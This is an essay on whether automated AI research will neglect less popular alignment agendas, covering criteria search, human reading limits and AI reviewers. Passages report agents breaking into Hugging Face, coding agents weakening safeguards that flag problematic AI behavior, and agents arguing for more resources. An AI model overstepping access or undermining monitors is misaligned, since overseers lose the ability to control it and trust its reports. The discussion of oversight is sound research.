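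One objection is that AI could also search over criteria. An agent that can write 1,000 training methods can also write 1,000 benchmarks, including some for agenda 7, and human metrics would then lose their influence over research as human methods did. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually propose their own alignment metrics. They worry that flaws in these metrics will be harder for people to spot than flaws in human metrics, and that each flaw will spread to all the research that optimizes the metric.

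### What would have to judge the criteria

Searching over criteria requires some way to tell a good criterion from a bad one. AlphaGo Zero could use the rules of Go. An alignment team might turn to more AI judges, but these help much less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge's scores correlate with true value at 0.3. Averaging 100 judges with independent errors would raise the correlation to 0.95. If the errors of any two judges correlate at 0.5, averaging 100 of them would raise it only to 0.40, and even an unlimited number would not raise it above 0.41.

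For the same reason, agreement between tests is weak evidence. Favoring benchmarks on which progress carries over to other benchmarks, as the August experiment allows, would reveal a criterion that rewards something specific to one benchmark, but not a flaw that all the benchmarks share. Scannell and Bosley make the same point about disease models, whose results can agree closely with one another and still fail to predict what happens in patients.

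Carlsmith suggests evaluating both a piece of research and the process that produced it. If people understand how an AI behaves on tasks they can check, they may be able to predict how well it does on tasks they can't. This avoids the need for a perfect test of every result, but it requires confidence that good behavior carries over from the tasks people can check to the ones they can't. Bowkis and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem, because measuring whether it carries over requires a way to evaluate the tasks people can't check.

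The remaining option is to try criteria on cases where people already know the answer. Bowkis and colleagues propose several sources of such cases:

- research projects finished after a model's training data ends, so that the model can't know how they turned out
- tasks that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert can't, which show whether a method of oversight helps the non-expert
- collections of papers in which one team has hidden errors for another team to find

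To search over many criteria, a team would need many research ideas whose true value it already knows. Suppose AI writes 1,000 criteria, and the team checks each against 20 such ideas. Even if all 1,000 are worthless and unrelated to one another, the best-scoring one will correlate with the true values at about 0.67 by chance. With 200 known ideas, the best-scoring worthless criterion reaches only about 0.23, so a criterion with a real correlation of 0.6 would stand out. More AI labor means more criteria to check, so the team needs more ideas of known value.

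The cases also have to resemble the ones the team will face. Scannell and Bosley recommend that researchers state a test's domain of validity, the range of conditions in which it works. Classical mechanics, for example, describes a jumping flea and the moons of Neptune but not the electrons in an atom. Alignment researchers can currently check their methods reliably only on AI systems weaker than people, so a criterion that does well on every known case could still fail on more capable systems.

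The cases with known answers will probably come mostly from agendas that people have already developed. If all 200 are about agendas 1 and 2, the team could select an excellent criterion for those without knowing whether it works for agenda 7. A funder who can't afford to develop agenda 7 could still pay for a few dozen such cases about it, which later researchers could use to recognize good work on that agenda.

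## How human attention and decisions select among directions

Even a test that correctly ranks work on agenda 7 has no effect until somebody assigns agents to that agenda, reads their findings and changes a real system as a result. People at AI companies still do much of the assigning, reading and changing, and more AI labor affects each of these jobs differently.

People can assign research directions in very little time. In Anthropic's April experiment, nine agents worked for five days from nine short phrases, and the same phrases could have directed nine thousand agents. The time needed to read results grows in proportion to their number. Deciding which results to use in real systems takes time in proportion to the number of systems instead, and even a large developer trains only a few leading models a year. People will therefore run out of time for reading first. Assigning directions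 and deciding which results to use take fewer hours, but they give whoever does them far more influence per hour.

### A hundred times as many reports

Suppose ten people each spend ten hours a week reading research reports, and a report takes an hour to read properly. Together they can read all 100 reports their organization produces each week, five of which are about agenda 7. Automated researchers then raise output to 10,000 reports a week, 500 of them about agenda 7, but the staff can still read only 100 reports a week.

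| Time per report | Reports read each week | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 | 1% |
| 6 minutes | 1,000 | 10% |
| 36 seconds | 10,000 | 100% |

If people pick 100 reports at random and read them properly, they will still read about five on agenda 7, as many as before, so higher output doesn't by itself reduce the attention a neglected agenda gets. But people rarely choose their reading at random, and those who choose by topic may read nothing on agenda 7. Skimming every report would give agenda 7 its share of the minutes. But six minutes per report may be enough to judge a variation on a familiar method and far too little to follow an unfamiliar argument, in which case agenda 7 would get very few favorable verdicts.

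The staff could also have AI condense every hundred reports into one. They could then read summaries of the whole output in their 100 hours, but what they learned about agenda 7 would depend on what the summaries included.

### Jurkovic on the respect of leaders

Vladimir_Nesov wants people to leave unfinished research for AI agents to complete. In a comment on Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic points out that this works only if someone decides that the agents will pursue the research. That could be the leaders of an AI company, or AI agents to which those leaders defer. Jurkovic thinks a company's agents are unlikely to work on a long-term research bet if its leaders don't respect it.

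He therefore argues that researchers today should put a lot of effort into credibility and into a widely accepted theory of change, meaning an account of how their research would lead to a good outcome. Without these, he expects the work to have been for nothing. If he is right, agenda 7 could be correct, clearly described and half finished and still get no agents, whereas agendas 1 and 2 have had years to win leaders over.

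Jurkovic also expects a period when agents carry out research well but manage it badly. AI companies would then want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents, and would be less likely to hire people without recognizable credentials or good relations with the companies. If so, people from the established agendas would get most of the supervising jobs, and early choices of agenda would persist through the staff as well as the leaders. He notes that his advice partly conflicts with itself, because the engineering-heavy projects he would postpone also produce results that outsiders can easily see and credit.

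He allows for two ways that agents might come to work on an unpopular direction. They might notice its value on their own and persuade the leaders to let them spend compute on it, or they might have enough freedom to need no permission. Persuasion requires the leaders' attention, and a proposal for agenda 7 would have to compete with thousands of others. A company worried about misaligned AI also has good reason to be wary when its agents argue for more resources. Agents that needed no permission would decide without the leaders, but they may have learned their judgment from a literature dominated by agendas 1 and 2.

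John Wentworth expects outsiders to pursue their own agendas with public models, so he thinks researchers should build the skills to use AI researchers productively and worry less about convincing leaders. Those skills may well be enough to get agenda 7 assigned and its results read. But a new alignment method doesn't make deployed models safer until a developer uses it, so Wentworth's outsiders would still have to convince somebody at a company.

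A disputed piece of history shows how much can depend on that last decision. *What just happened?*, an essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, says that around 2018 alignment researchers had three proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than people. One of them, iterated amplification, would have combined many systems that imitate humans into a more capable but still safe system. The same researchers then spent their engineering effort on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. That work led to OpenAI's InstructGPT and supplied techniques for ChatGPT. According to the essay, someone interested only in more capable AI would have done little of it differently.

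Paul Christiano, who had proposed iterated amplification, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good dialogue. The essay replies that OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The essay is one participant's account, based partly on memory and openly critical of former colleagues' motives. If it is roughly right, an early agenda had a large and lasting effect, but mainly through the part that made a better product.

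### How OpenAI's researchers spend their attention

OpenAI's November 2026 study of its own research, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives some idea of how far people can spread their attention across agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the average researcher's agents worked 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day in October, eleven times the earlier figure. On a typical day, over two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest moment. These figures measure activity and are weak evidence of the quality of the output.

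OpenAI also estimated how often agents finish a delegated task without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may have changed what they delegate over those months, so better agents may not account for the whole improvement. A higher success rate also doesn't always save attention. At these rates, if a researcher delegated five of the longer tasks each week in March and ten in October, the weekly number that failed or needed help would have risen from about 4.4 to 6.5, because delegation grew faster than the failure rate fell.

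A person who delegates *n* tasks, a share *f* of which need attention, has *n* × *f* tasks to deal with. To delegate a hundred times as many without spending more time, the person would need *f* to fall a hundredfold, from 65% to 0.65% for the longer tasks. Even among successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, people had intervened at least once in more than half over the previous six months, according to OpenAI's September post.

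More experiments also mean more results to interpret. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's compute had also grown significantly, so agents were not the only cause of the increase.

OpenAI's data on where researchers directed their effort suggest that human attention can move quickly. Contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI connects the rise to new hires, transfers into safety work and the aftermath of July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This counts against the idea that attention stays where early choices put it. But a public incident helped move people, and research on a failure that hasn't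 happened yet may not get that help. The figure also covers safety as a whole, so it doesn't show which agendas gained.

A security decision at OpenAI moved compute within days. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. In the following week, the processors allocated to models of that class fell by a further 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analyzed. Allocation to other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Jurkovic seems right about who controls a company's research, at least for now. But deciding to restrict a model for security is easier than judging which research agenda is best, and leaders may be much slower to choose an agenda.

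A survey of 101 people suggests that human attention isn't yet the scarcest input. The median researcher would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier coding agents. If judgment were very scarce, we might expect researchers to give up a smaller share of headcount than of compute. However, a team includes people who mostly write code, whom agents can replace most easily, so it could lose 40% of its members and still keep the few who choose its directions.

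Interviewees in the study still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas. AI may therefore choose more of the research directions while people are still struggling to read the results.

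### One researcher and a proof of 13 million lines

People can supervise far more work when a computer can check the results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any *n* above 2. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of 1995 had taken months of work to verify. Claude wrote the new proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

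Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that one researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days. At one line a second, that researcher would have needed about 90 forty-hour weeks to read the proof. Nobody had to read it all, because a proof that passes Lean's check is correct if the final statement and the definitions behind it are right.

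The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. The software therefore did much of the coordination that a human manager would otherwise have had to do.

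In November, Martin and colleagues removed the platform and the researcher's steering. One lead agent and 999 helpers, running on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third of the output. They organized themselves through a shared database, and a grader checked each proof they submitted. The run used at least ten times as many agents as before, with almost no human direction apart from automatic reminders of the time left.

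People had still made the main choices in advance. They gave the agents a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the definitions and 47 results from the September proof. The agents did not need to judge whether this was the right theorem to work on. So the experiment is strong evidence that human reading need not limit research that has a perfect automatic check, but it provides no evidence about choosing between agendas.

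People still have to check results themselves where an automatic check is missing or incomplete. On October 6, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors read the agents' two papers and rejected both. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, but only people who knew the questions well could judge the answers, and the same would be true of much alignment research.

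### What human science did with extra capacity

Human science has already grown enormously, so its history offers a test of whether more capacity spreads attention over more directions. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that citations become more concentrated when a field publishes more papers each year. In electrical and electronic engineering, for example:

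| Papers published per year | Citations to the most-cited 1% | Citations to the least-cited half |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| About 100,000 | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

In large fields, the list of most-cited papers changes less from year to year, and a new paper is less likely to join it. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on well-known work, while new ideas arrive too fast for any of them to gather a following. The evidence is correlational, and large fields might also slow down because they have used up their easy discoveries. Still, we would expect this pattern if early agendas continued to hold attention as output grew.

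Genetics is a closer parallel, because a single experiment can now measure the activity of nearly all of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes. Yet most papers are about a small minority of genes. In *Large-Scale Investigation of the Reasons Why Potentially Important Genes Are Ignored*, Stoeger and colleagues (2018) used a small set of each gene's chemical, physical and biological properties, together with what researchers knew about related genes in other organisms, to predict how many papers had been written about it. Several of these properties made a gene easy to study with older methods. The researchers also found that young scientists who worked on little-studied genes were less likely to go on to lead a research group.

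A follow-up by Richardson and colleagues (2024), *Understudied Genes Are Lost in a Leap from Genome-Wide Assays to Reporting of Results*, found that researchers drop little-studied genes when they report their results. These genes turn up among the hits of genome-wide experiments, but scientists tend to put better-known genes in the titles and abstracts, and later studies that cite the experiments also pass over the little-studied ones. If alignment research works the same way, a thousand agents could test agenda 7 and get good results, and the field could still ignore those results.

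In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the range of topics studied was 4.63% narrower with AI, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people toward areas that already have plenty of data.

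The contraction is small, at under 5%, and may partly reflect ambitious scientists both adopting AI sooner and choosing popular topics. Most of the papers also predate agents that can run a project, so the study is about people with better tools. Even so, anyone who expects cheaper research to broaden science would have predicted an expansion.

More recent data suggest that scientists have begun to let AI help choose directions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. When exploring directions, the scientists often asked AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. They asked for clarification, checking or revision after only about a third of requests, and more often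 when the task needed more expertise. If many scientists ask similar models for directions, idea collapse could narrow their choices before they read any results.

### Careers or overload

Human scientists may crowd into the same research directions because of careers and citations, which AI agents don't have. The career penalty that Stoeger and colleagues found supports this explanation. If careers are the main cause, automated researchers should spread out far more than people do, and the history of human science is a poor guide to what they will do.

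But careers can't easily explain all of it. Richardson and colleagues found that papers on little-studied genes may even receive more citations than others, so chasing citations doesn't fully explain why researchers avoid those genes. Chu and Evans's explanation depends on how much readers can absorb, so it would apply even if authors had no career incentives. If AI agents took over the authors' work, the same readers would have more to read.

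Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much more AI agents could write than people could read. If 10,000 agents each produced 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, they would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute, 40 hours a week, would read roughly 100 million words a day. The agents' output would therefore have to shrink by a factor of about 10,000 before these people could read it all. Lermen projects that this factor will reach about a million within four years if the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been doubling every seven months.

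The estimate counts everything the agents write, including their intermediate reasoning. That suits Lermen's purpose of catching misaligned agents, but someone choosing between agendas mainly needs the conclusions. If agents write one page of conclusions for every thousand pages of reasoning, the gap shrinks from a factor of 10,000 to about ten. At Lermen's growth rate, it would grow to a hundred in about two years. A field would have some time to adapt to the smaller gap, but people would still see a shrinking share of the results, through summaries that leave out more each year.

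Agents without careers may explore agenda 7 more willingly than people would, but overloaded readers may become less likely to notice what the agents find. The gene studies suggest that the second effect could cancel much of the first, since cheap tools had already made looking much easier.

### AI reviewers

The obvious solution is to have AI do the reading, as it already does for some purposes. In the November Fermat experiment, a classifier checked every command before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed each of the team's actions afterward. AI reviewers could read all 10,000 weekly reports in the earlier example and would give agenda 7 as much time as any other.

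People would then need to know whether the reviewers were reliable. Lermen points out that a reliable automated overseer is one of the goals of alignment research, so assuming one to supervise that research is partly circular. Agents may also interfere with their supervision. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in an October incident report that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. And people tend to check less after the first few rounds of an automated process go well, which Lermen thinks is especially dangerous when the work is hard to spot-check.

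Random sampling is the best argument that AI reviewers save human attention. Suppose the AI passes 50 of the 10,000 weekly reports to the staff and rejects the rest. The staff spend half their 100 hours on the reports it passed and half on 50 rejected reports chosen at random. If 5% of the rejections are wrong, the staff have a 92% chance of finding at least one error in the first week. That chance would be the same if the agents produced a million reports, because it depends on the sample size and the error rate. A fixed staff can therefore keep track of a reviewer's ordinary mistakes however fast output grows.

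Random sampling is likely to miss rare mistakes. Suppose the AI wrongly rejects only ten reports, and they are the ten best of the week. The staff's random sample of 50 rejected reports has only about a 5% chance of including one of them. If all ten are about agenda 7, which supplies 500 of the rejected reports, the staff could raise the chance to about 65% by drawing the whole sample from those 500. They would also have to recognize within an hour that a report on an unfamiliar subject is excellent.

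Sampling by agenda takes little effort, but somebody has to keep agenda 7 as a separate category and decide that it deserves half the staff's reading time for a while. If AI takes over that decision too, its ranking of the agendas determines where people look for its mistakes.
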